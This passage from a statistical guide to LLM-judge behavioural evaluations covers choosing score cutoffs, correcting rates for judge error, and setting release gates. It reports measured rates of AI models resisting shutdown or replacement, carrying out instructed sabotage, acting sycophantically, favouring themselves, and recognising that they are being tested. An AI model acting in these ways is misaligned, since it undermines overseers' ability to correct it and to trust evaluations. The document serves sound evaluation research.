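| Delusional sycophancy | 0.00 | Kimi K2 Thinking 0.02, Gemini 2.5 Pro 0.88 | 5 turns |
| Instructed sabotage | 0.00 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview 0.07, most GPT models 0.12 to 0.49 | 15 turns |
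| Self-preservation | 0.10 | Gemini 3 Pro Preview 0.07, Claude Opus 4.1 0.85 | 5 turns |
| Self-preferential bias | 0.43 | most GPT models 0.53 to 0.61 | 1 turn |

Comparisons along a row are the strongest. Claude Opus 4.5 resisted shutdown or replacement far less often than Claude Opus 4.1, under the same judge and the same description of the behaviour. The judge's errors would have to differ enormously between the two models to produce that 75-point gap. The gap between Claude Opus 4.5 (0.10) and Gemini 3 Pro Preview (0.07) could easily be chance, because these rates amount to about 30 and 21 transcripts out of 300. The judge was also a Claude model, which is a further reason to doubt that comparison.

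Gupta and colleagues found some support for trusting such rankings. They repeated the self-preference test on four Claude models under different settings and measured how consistently the models kept their order, on a scale from 0 (no consistency) to 1 (the same order every time). The order held up fairly well when they varied the number of example transcripts (0.66) or the length of the conversation (0.63), but poorly when they varied how much the models running the evaluation reasoned (0.38). Claude Sonnet 4.5 remained the least biased in nearly every version.

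The two zeros also support a fairly strong claim. A rate of 0.00 means that at most one of 300 transcripts scored 7 or above. The judge can't have raised many false alarms, because they would have increased the rate, but it could have missed cases. If no transcript reached the cutoff, the long-run observed rate could be as high as about 1%, and if the judge caught only one in four of this model's true cases, the true rate could be about 4%. The judge gave many high scores to other models on the same tests, so it can probably recognise the behaviours at least some of the time.

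Comparing traits by reading down the column can mislead people. Self-preferential bias has by far the highest figure, 0.43, but for several reasons this doesn't show that it is the model's worst trait.

The sabotage and self-preference tests measure different things. Gupta and colleagues designed the sabotage test to measure the model's ability to carry out an assigned hidden task, not any motivation of its own. A score of zero could mean that the model refused or that it tried and failed, and neither shows how often it would sabotage something unprompted. The self-preference test counts how often the model favours an option linked to itself, such as a paper abstract with its name on it. An impartial model choosing among three equally good abstracts would pick the one with its name on it a third of the time. The judge is supposed to look for bias, not just the choice, but a single choice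 often gives it little evidence. Anthropic's earlier test avoided this problem by measuring how much the model's choices changed when its name was on an option.

The tests also differ in settings that affect the rates. The self-preference test is the only one with a single turn, and Gupta and colleagues found that longer conversations tend to lower the rate because the model can take back a biased answer. Models had no room to reason before replying in the sycophancy test and a little in the self-preservation test. In other runs, more reasoning clearly reduced self-preference in Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Opus 4.5 was also one of only four models that repeatedly showed signs of recognising they were being tested. If it recognised the shutdown scenarios more easily than the harmless-looking choice between abstracts, the differences between its rates would partly reflect how recognisable each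 test was.

Ordinary judge error could also reverse the order. Suppose the true rate of self-preference is 22%, and the judge catches 90% of cases but wrongly flags 30% of the rest. The observed rate is then 43%. If the true rate of self-preservation is 25%, and the judge catches only 40% of cases and wrongly flags none of the rest, the observed rate is 10%. These error rates are invented and rather high, but nobody has published the real ones.

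The traits also differ in how much harm they can do. A model that picks its own abstract is being petty, but a safety team would want to know about a model that acts to stop people from shutting it down, even if it did so only one time in a thousand. The 0.10 for resisting shutdown could easily deserve more attention than the 0.43 for picking its own abstract, because the rates don't measure harm.

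### When a model has to pass every gate

A company with eight behavioural evaluations may require a model to pass all of them. Small errors then add up. If gate i wrongly fails a sound model with probability f_i, and the gates err independently, the chance that a sound model fails at least one is:

1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f₈)

With a false-fail rate of 5% at every gate, the chance that a sound model fails at least one of the eight gates is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. If one borrowed cutoff raises the rate at a single gate to 20%, the total becomes 44%, and nearly half of the sound models that fail do so at that gate. The company may then conclude that its models have a persistent problem with the behaviour that gate tests.

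Independence is probably a poor assumption when the same judge scores all eight behaviours. With equal rates, the total failure rate could be as low as 5% if a strict judge fails the same models on every behaviour, or as high as 40% if no model fails more than one. With one gate at 20%, the total could range from 20% to 55%.

A misplaced cutoff can also make a model fail a gate it should pass, and a larger sample can make that error more likely because it reduces only random variation. The model described earlier has a true rate of 10% for both sabotage and sycophancy. If each gate allows an observed rate of up to 15%, then with 200 responses per behaviour the model wrongly fails the sabotage gate about 3% of the time and the sycophancy gate about 95% of the time. With 1,000 responses per behaviour, it almost never fails the sabotage gate and almost always fails the sycophancy gate.

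With eight independent gates, the company would need a false-fail rate of about 0.6% at each to bring the overall rate back to 5%. If the false fails are due to chance, it can get there by collecting more responses. The more obvious fix is to raise the limit at every gate, but that would also pass more models that misbehave.

Extra gates can hide this problem by failing bad models for the wrong reason. Suppose a model is dangerously deceptive but fine in every other way, and the deception gate misses it 20% of the time. Each of the other seven gates wrongly fails it 5% of the time. If the gates' errors are independent, the model passes all eight about 14% of the time, because another gate, such as the flattery gate, sometimes fails it by mistake. The company's record therefore looks better than its deception gate alone would justify, and correcting the flattery cutoff will make that record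 worse by removing some of the mistaken failures that stopped deceptive models.

### Selection accuracy when some criteria are biased

The last section showed how to find criteria that work differently for two model families, but not how many wrong decisions those criteria cause. In 2004, Millsap and Kwok proposed a method for estimating that number, and Lai, Kwok and colleagues turned it into a free program in *Understanding the Impact of Partial Factorial Invariance on Selection Accuracy* (2017). "Partial invariance" means that some items on a test work alike for every group and others don't.

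The method uses the same factor model as the invariance tests, with intercepts α, loadings λ and residual variances θ. If the construct has mean κ and variance φ in a group, that group's total scores have:

mean = Σα + κΣλ

variance = φ(Σλ)² + Σθ

The correlation between the total and the construct is √φ × Σλ divided by the standard deviation of the total. If both are normally distributed, these quantities determine the share of the group in each of four categories: people who belong above the line and score above it, people who belong above it but score below it, and the two corresponding categories for people who belong below it. The program sets the line on the construct so that it selects the same share of people as the test cutoff. From the four shares it calculates the proportion selected, the sensitivity, the specificity (the share of people belonging below the line whom the test leaves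 out) and the success ratio (the share of selected people who belong above the line). The analyst does this once with the biased items as they are and once with the groups' values averaged, as if the items were fair. The difference between the two runs is the practical effect of the bias.

Lai and colleagues illustrate the method with a four-item test that selects the top 25% of two groups of equal size. The reference group's true average is half a standard deviation higher than the comparison group's.

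| Version of the test | Comparison group selected | Sensitivity in that group |
|---|---|---|
| All items fair | 18.9% | 64% |
| Three intercepts differ | 18.4% | 63% |
| Three intercepts and two loadings differ | 16.1% | 53% |

In the middle version, three of the four items are biased, but almost nothing changes. One intercept is 0.23 higher for the comparison group and two are lower, by 0.075 and 0.265, which lowers the total by only 0.11 on a scale with a standard deviation of about 3. An invariance test might reject this version, but a team could reasonably keep using it. In the last version, the biases offset each other less, and weaker loadings make the total a poorer measure of the construct. This version misses nearly half of the people in the comparison group whom it should select.

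Even the fair version has unequal error rates. Its sensitivity is 68% in the reference group and 64% in the comparison group, because the groups really differ and more of the comparison group's true cases lie close to the cutoff. So if a judge is slightly more sensitive to sycophancy in one model than in another, that alone doesn't prove that the rubric is biased.

Lai and colleagues analysed four items about a lack of positive feelings from a depression scale, using data from 4,903 older people in China and 1,903 in the Netherlands. One item worked differently in the two countries. With a cutoff of 8 points, sensitivity among the Dutch was 46%, but it would have been 61% if the item had worked the same way in both. The researchers present this as a demonstration of the method, not an assessment of the scale. The biased item also raised the Dutch success ratio from 54% to 70%, because it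 made the test stricter for Dutch respondents and the few people selected were clearer cases. A team that reviewed only those people would have thought that the bias had improved the test. The same mistake can happen when people validate a judge by checking only the responses it flagged.

Few researchers take this step. Lai and colleagues reviewed 79 published studies that tested real data for invariance and cited Millsap and Kwok, and found that only one had carried out the analysis.

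*Classification Accuracy of Multidimensional Tests* (Lai and Zhang, 2021) extended the method to decisions that combine several traits. In its opening example, an employer wants to select the top 10% of applicants from two groups of equal size and ability. Because some test items are biased, the employer selects 13.4% of one group and 6.7% of the other.

Their real data came from a short personality questionnaire that 564 people answered. They combined five traits into one weighted score and selected the top 25%. Because some items were biased, only 935 equally qualified men would be selected for every 1,000 women. The effect was larger when they analysed extraversion or neuroticism alone. The bias on extraversion favoured women and that on neuroticism favoured men, so the two partly cancelled in the combined score.

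Biases don't cancel in this way when a model has to pass a separate gate for each trait. In an invented example, two model families face a sycophancy gate and an honesty gate, each with a false-fail rate of 5%, so a sound model fails at least one about 10% of the time. Bias then raises the false-fail rate to 15% on sycophancy for the first family and on honesty for the second. The two biases might offset each other completely on a combined score, but with separate gates, sound models from both families now fail at least one gate about 19% of the time. A team that compares only the overall failure rates will see no difference between the families.

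## Choosing a remedy and reporting it

In the earlier example, a model sabotages and flatters equally often but has observed rates of 10.8% for sabotage and 19.8% for sycophancy. A team could move the sycophancy cutoff, correct the 19.8% arithmetically, or report both figures unchanged with a warning not to compare them. These options require different amounts of labelling, and none solves the problem completely.

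| Remedy | What it needs | What it fixes | What it leaves unfixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep one cutoff | Nothing new | Room to tune results trait by trait | Unequal meanings and error rates |
| Set a cutoff for each behaviour | Labels for each behaviour | Cutoffs that miss too much or flag too much | Bias in the observed rates |
| Pool information across behaviours | A few labels on many behaviours | Erratic cutoffs based on few labels | Poor fit for unusual behaviours |
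| Map scores onto a reference distribution | A reference group for each behaviour | A judge that scores one behaviour higher than another | Misranked responses, unequal seriousness |
| Correct the observed rates | Labels for each behaviour | Bias in the overall rate | Mistakes about single responses |
| Report without a cutoff | Nothing new | Dependence on one arbitrary line | Whether a point means the same on both scales |

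### The case for one shared cutoff

A shared cutoff is simple, and a team can fix it before seeing any results. It needs no labels, so a tool like Bloom can apply it to a new behaviour immediately. It also leaves less room for tuning. If the possible cutoffs are 6, 7 and 8, a team choosing one shared cutoff has three options, while a team choosing separately for each of eight behaviours has 3⁸, or 6,561, sets of cutoffs to pick from. With that many sets, a team close to a release date is likely to find reasons to choose one that lets the model pass.

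Separate cutoffs can also be worse than a shared one. A team with only ten labelled cases of sabotage might lower its cutoff from 7 to 4 because of two odd transcripts.

These are good arguments for fixing cutoffs in advance, but cutoffs fixed in advance can still differ between behaviours. A team can pre-register a rule, such as "use the cutoff with the lowest expected loss, counting a miss as five mistaken flags". It then labels responses from older models, chooses each cutoff on half the labels, measures the error rates on the other half, and freezes everything before it scores the new model. This protects against tuning about as well as a single cutoff does, as long as someone outside the team can confirm the dates.

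The team can still look at other cutoffs afterwards if it labels them as secondary. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (2026) fixed its definition of a near-tie at one percentage point and treated results at other thresholds as sensitivity analyses, not as extra confirmatory tests.

Reusing a cutoff without new labels is easiest to defend in screening, where people read whatever the judge flags. Suppose a team runs 10,000 sabotage transcripts through its judge and reads the 60 that score 9 or above. A badly placed cutoff wastes some reading time, but no model fails because of a mistaken flag.

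Screening doesn't show how common sabotage is, though. If the team also reads 200 random transcripts from the other 9,940 and finds no sabotage, about 1.5% of those 9,940 could still contain it, or roughly 150 missed cases. The team can report that it found some sabotage, or that it found none among the highest scores, but not that sabotage is rare.

### Borrowing strength when labels are few

A team with a few labels on each of many behaviours can compromise between a shared cutoff and separate ones. Statisticians call this partial pooling. For each behaviour, the team combines the cutoff suggested by that behaviour's own labels with the average across behaviours:

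pooled cutoff = w × own cutoff + (1 − w) × average cutoff

w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

Here τ is how much the right cutoff typically varies between behaviours, and s is the standard error of this behaviour's own estimate. In an invented example, the average cutoff is 6.5, τ is 1 point, and the cutoff estimated from the deference labels is 4. With 20 labels and a standard error of 2, w is 0.2 and the pooled cutoff is 6. With 200 labels, the standard error falls to about 0.63, w rises to 0.71, and the pooled cutoff is 4.7.

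Pooling works well if the behaviours are similar. But the rarest behaviours have the fewest labels, so pooling pulls their cutoffs most strongly towards the average, and they may also differ most. A team with only four behaviours also can't estimate τ reliably. A pooled cutoff seems fine as a provisional setting for a new behaviour, but I would not want a release to depend on it.

### Correcting the observed rate

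A team that knows the judge's error rates can work backwards from the observed rate to the true one. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for disease screening:

estimated true rate = (observed rate − false-positive rate) / (sensitivity − false-positive rate)

In the example, the judge has a sensitivity of 90% for both behaviours and false-positive rates of 2% for sabotage and 12% for sycophancy:

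- Sabotage: (10.8 − 2) / (90 − 2) = 8.8 / 88 = 10%
- Sycophancy: (19.8 − 12) / (90 − 12) = 7.8 / 78 = 10%

Both rates return to the true 10%, although the individual flags are no more accurate than before.

The correction works only with error rates for the behaviour being measured. If the team measured error rates only on sycophancy and reused them for sabotage, it would get a corrected sabotage rate of (10.8 − 12) / 78, or −1.5%, which is impossible. Reusing the sabotage error rates for sycophancy would give 20.2%, slightly further from the truth than the uncorrected figure.

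Fiedler found the same problem when reusing error rates across models. On the biology questions, Mistral Large's raw verdicts put Gemma 12.7 points behind Qwen, although Gemma was actually ahead. Correcting both models with one shared set of error rates widened that false gap to 33 points.

### How uncertain a corrected rate is

The bottom of the fraction, sensitivity minus the false-positive rate, is called Youden's J. It measures how well the judge separates cases from non-cases. As sensitivity nears the false-positive rate, J nears zero, and dividing by it magnifies every error in the estimate. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives the approximate variance:

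variance = [p(1 − p)/n + (1 − π)² f(1 − f)/m₀ + π² s(1 − s)/m₁] / (s − f)²

Here p is the observed rate among n judged responses, π is the corrected rate, s is the sensitivity and f is the false-positive rate. The team estimated s from m₁ labelled cases and f from m₀ labelled non-cases.

With 1,000 judged responses and 100 labels of each kind, the 95% margin is about 3.6 points for sabotage and 8 points for sycophancy. Both estimates are 10%, but the true rate of sycophancy could be from 2% to 18%. A weaker judge makes the margin much wider. The next table keeps the true rate at 10% and the false-positive rate at 12%.

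| Sensitivity | Youden's J | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.78 | ±8 points |
| 50% | 0.38 | ±16 points |
| 30% | 0.18 | ±34 points |

Judging more responses hardly reduces the margin, because most of the uncertainty comes from the labels. With 10,000 responses instead of 1,000, the margin for the best judge in the table only falls to about 7.5 points. Dividing the labels by the paper's rule helps more. In this example, the rule would assign about 163 of the 200 labels to non-cases, which cuts the margin to 6.7 points.

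The paper also has an example in which about 200 labels give an interval less than 10 points wide, but it is a poor guide to how many labels a team will need, because the observed rate equals the false-positive rate. The corrected rate is therefore zero, and the interval can extend only upwards. On real data from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on chatbots' answers, the average intervals were 18 to 27 points wide.

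A corrected rate can be negative when the false-positive rate comes from very few labels. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), one dataset had only three labels for estimating the false-positive rate, and three of its four corrected rates fell below zero. The study kept the raw rates as its main results. A team with a negative rate should collect more labels rather than round the result up to zero, which would hide the problem.

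The formula also treats responses as independent. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), which used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of review comments were similar, resampled whole papers to allow for related pairs. It also redrew the judge's sensitivity and specificity with each resample, so the intervals reflected uncertainty from both the sampling and the judge's error rates.

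### Whether to correct at all

People could instead label a random sample of responses and report the rate they find. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) compares the Rogan-Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, which combines human labels with judge verdicts more directly. Prediction-powered inference subtracts the judge's average overcount on the labelled sample from the judge's observed rate. If the judge flags 20% of the sample and people flag 10.5%, the team subtracts 9.5 percentage points. A tuned version gives the judge's verdicts less weight when they are less informative.

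Their variance formulas give these margins for the sycophancy example if people label 200 random responses and the judge scores another 1,000:

| Method | 95% margin |
|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±6.5 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±5.2 points |
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 points |
| Tuned prediction-powered inference | ±3.5 points |

The Rogan-Gladen correction does worse here than using human labels alone, which isn't unusual. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* gives a condition for when the correction does better. Under that condition, a judge with equal sensitivity and specificity needs about 93% on both when the true rate is 10%, and about 99% when it is 1%.

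The Rogan-Gladen correction has an important advantage over plain prediction-powered inference. It remains valid when the true rate of a behaviour differs between the labelled and tested responses, provided the judge's error rates stay the same. Plain prediction-powered inference needs labels from a random sample of the responses under test, so if the team deliberately collected extra cases of a rare behaviour, the result will be biased unless the team reweights them.

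In *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer*, Crayton (2026) asked six models about invented films, cities and scientists, then measured how often they made unsupported claims after different follow-up prompts. The automatic scorer had an overall F1 score of 0.916 (F1 combines precision and sensitivity, and 1 is perfect), but its false-positive rate ranged from 2.6% to 33.3% between prompts. The samples were too small to rule out chance as the reason for this variation.

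The scorer found 11.3 points more unsupported claims after a prompt that confidently insisted the invented thing existed than after a neutral prompt. Correcting the scores for each prompt separately reduced the gap to 3.2 points, but the interval ran from −14.6 to +19.7 because each correction relied on only 48 labels. When another language model rated all the responses directly, the gap was 7 points, with an interval from 2.1 to 11.8. Rating the same cases under both prompts gave a much more precise estimate than the correction, though no people checked those ratings.

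A company can also leave the observed rate alone and move the gate, as *Noisy but Valid* (2026) proposes:

observed limit = false-positive rate + (sensitivity − false-positive rate) × true limit

If the company tolerates a true rate of 15%, the observed limit becomes 15.2% for sabotage and 23.7% for sycophancy. With these limits, the example model now passes the sycophancy gate. The adjusted limits are only as certain as the error rates used to calculate them, so the company still needs a safety margin.

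### Mapping scores onto human ones

Mapping changes the scores before anyone applies a cutoff. *ActTraitBench* (Yang, Miao and colleagues, May 2026) is a benchmark that does this for personality traits. It has 11 scenarios, each aimed at one facet of personality, such as trust or anxiety. A person or model picks a number from 0 to 99, such as how many points to share, and then explains the choice. GPT-5.4 scores the response from 1 to 5.

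Yang and colleagues then used quantile mapping, a relative of equipercentile equating, separately for each facet:

1. Find the raw score's percentile range among the judge's scores for that facet.
2. Find the same percentile range among human scores.
3. Replace the raw score with the average human score in that range.

If a 4 for trust covers the 60th to 85th percentiles of the judge's scores, and human scores in the same percentile range average 3.6, every 4 becomes a 3.6. This corrects a judge that gives high scores too rarely on one facet and too often on another. The mapping never reverses the order of two scores, so it can't correct a judge that ranks responses in the wrong order.

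The judge agreed closely with four people who scored 200 responses from five of the scenarios. Its weighted kappa against their median score was 0.905. It matched that median exactly for 64% of responses and was within one point for 98.5%. This is good agreement if the scores are averaged, but a one-point error on a five-point scale can easily move a response across a cutoff.

The validation doesn't test the mapping, which relies on a stronger assumption. The human scale comes from a personality questionnaire, and people's scores in the scenarios correlated only modestly with their questionnaire answers, from 0.21 for trust to 0.54 for productiveness. The researchers had revised or replaced scenarios that didn't correlate, which may have inflated these figures. Applying the scale to AI models assumes that a choice reveals the same trait in a model as in a person. Yang and colleagues acknowledge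 this and add that their participants were a fairly homogeneous group who answered in Chinese.

The mapping would need a distribution of human scores for sycophancy or sabotage, and such data hardly exist. A team could ask office workers to respond to the same café budget, but few people have been in a position to sabotage an airline's booking system. Even with such data, the mapping would only make the cutoffs equally rare among people, which doesn't make them equally serious.

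### Showing results at every cutoff

A team can show how much its choice of cutoff matters, whichever cutoff it chooses. Dong, Feng and colleagues ran a small version of this check in *Agent-ValueBench* (May 2026). Their benchmark gives AI agents tasks that bring two values into conflict, and a judge scores how strongly the agent's actions express each value. For the check, they counted a task as a near-tie if the two scores were within 0.5 of each other, a tolerance they had set in advance. Three psychologists scored 100 of the agents' runs, and the researchers compared the psychologists' verdicts with the judge's at four tolerances.

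| Tolerance | Near-ties by human scores | Human and judge verdicts agree |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 | 88% |
| 0.25 | 9 | 90% |
| 0.50 | 15 | 92% |
| 0.75 | 21 | 90% |

Agreement hardly depends on the tolerance, since the whole range amounts to four runs out of 100. But the check provides little information about the benchmark's main results. The benchmark's rankings of values count only exact ties as ties, so changing the tolerance can't affect them. A team should run its sensitivity check on the figure it plans to publish.

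For a behavioural evaluation, that means drawing a curve of the observed rate against the cutoff. The judge has already scored every response, so this costs almost nothing:

1. For each behaviour, calculate the share of responses at or above every possible cutoff.
2. Plot the cutoff along the bottom and the share up the side, with one line for each model. Use a logarithmic scale if the behaviour is rare.
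3. Add an interval at each point by resampling whole scenarios.
4. Mark the chosen cutoff and the gate's limit.

In the earlier invented reference set, the sycophancy rate is 25% at a cutoff of 6, 16% at 7 and 7% at 8. With a limit of 20%, the models fail at 6 and pass at 7, so readers should know that moving the cutoff by one point changes the result. The sabotage rates at the same cutoffs are 2%, 1% and 0.5%, and the models pass at all three cutoffs. If two models' rates are plotted against the cutoff and the lines cross, the models' ranking depends on the cutoff.

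*Not Worth Another Token* (2026), a study of research agents, summarises a similar sweep by reporting the widest range of thresholds around the published one for which quality stays within 2%. A team could likewise write "the model passes at any sycophancy cutoff from 7 to 10".

A flat curve means few responses score near the cutoff, but it doesn't show that the scores are right. A judge that gives every act of sabotage a 2 also produces a flat curve. A team with labels can check further by correcting the observed rate at each cutoff. In the earlier deference example, this brings the rates at cutoffs of 5 and 6 to the true 10%. If the corrected rates differ from each other by more than chance would explain, the labelled responses probably don't resemble the ones under test.

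### Leaving the cutoff out

Publishing only averages can hide the cases that matter most. A model that does something terrible in two of 100 transcripts, scoring 10 on those and 1 on the rest, averages 1.18. So does a model that is slightly off in 18 of 100 transcripts, scoring 2 on those and 1 on the rest.

To compare two models on one behaviour, a team can instead report how often a random response from one model scores higher than a random response from the other, counting ties as half. This measure needs no cutoff and uses only the order of the judge's scores, not the size of the gaps between them. The judge must still treat both models alike, and the result doesn't show whether either model is good enough to release.

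### Matching the method to the purpose

| Purpose | Method |
|---|---|
| Find extreme cases for people to read | Shared cutoff, plus a random sample of lower scores |
| Try out a new behaviour with few labels | Pooled cutoff, marked as provisional |
| Notice a model that is unusual for its kind | Percentiles in a fixed reference group |
| Compare two models on one behaviour | Same cutoff for both, error rates for each model, and the full curve |
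| Estimate how common a behaviour is | Random human labels, combined with judge verdicts |
| Compare two behaviours in one model | Cutoffs matched on a stated meaning, with corrected rates and intervals |
| Decide on a release | Separate cutoffs based on seriousness, fixed in advance, with limits that allow for judge error |

A report that relies on any of these methods should state:

- **The origin of each cutoff:** which behaviour and models the team used to set it, what it is meant to keep equal, and when the team fixed it.
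- **Labels per behaviour:** the numbers of cases and non-cases, who labelled them, and how the team sampled them.
- **Error rates:** sensitivity and the false-positive rate for each behaviour, with intervals, and whether the published rates are raw or corrected. For comparisons between models, Fiedler also recommends reporting the difference in Youden's J.
- **The judge:** its exact version, prompt and rubric.
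- **Neighbouring cutoffs:** the result one point above and one point below each cutoff, and whether the decision changes.
- **Triggers for recalibration:** the changes after which the team will check its cutoffs again. Crayton would require a new validation after any change to the prompts, label definitions, judge, target models, sampling or raters.
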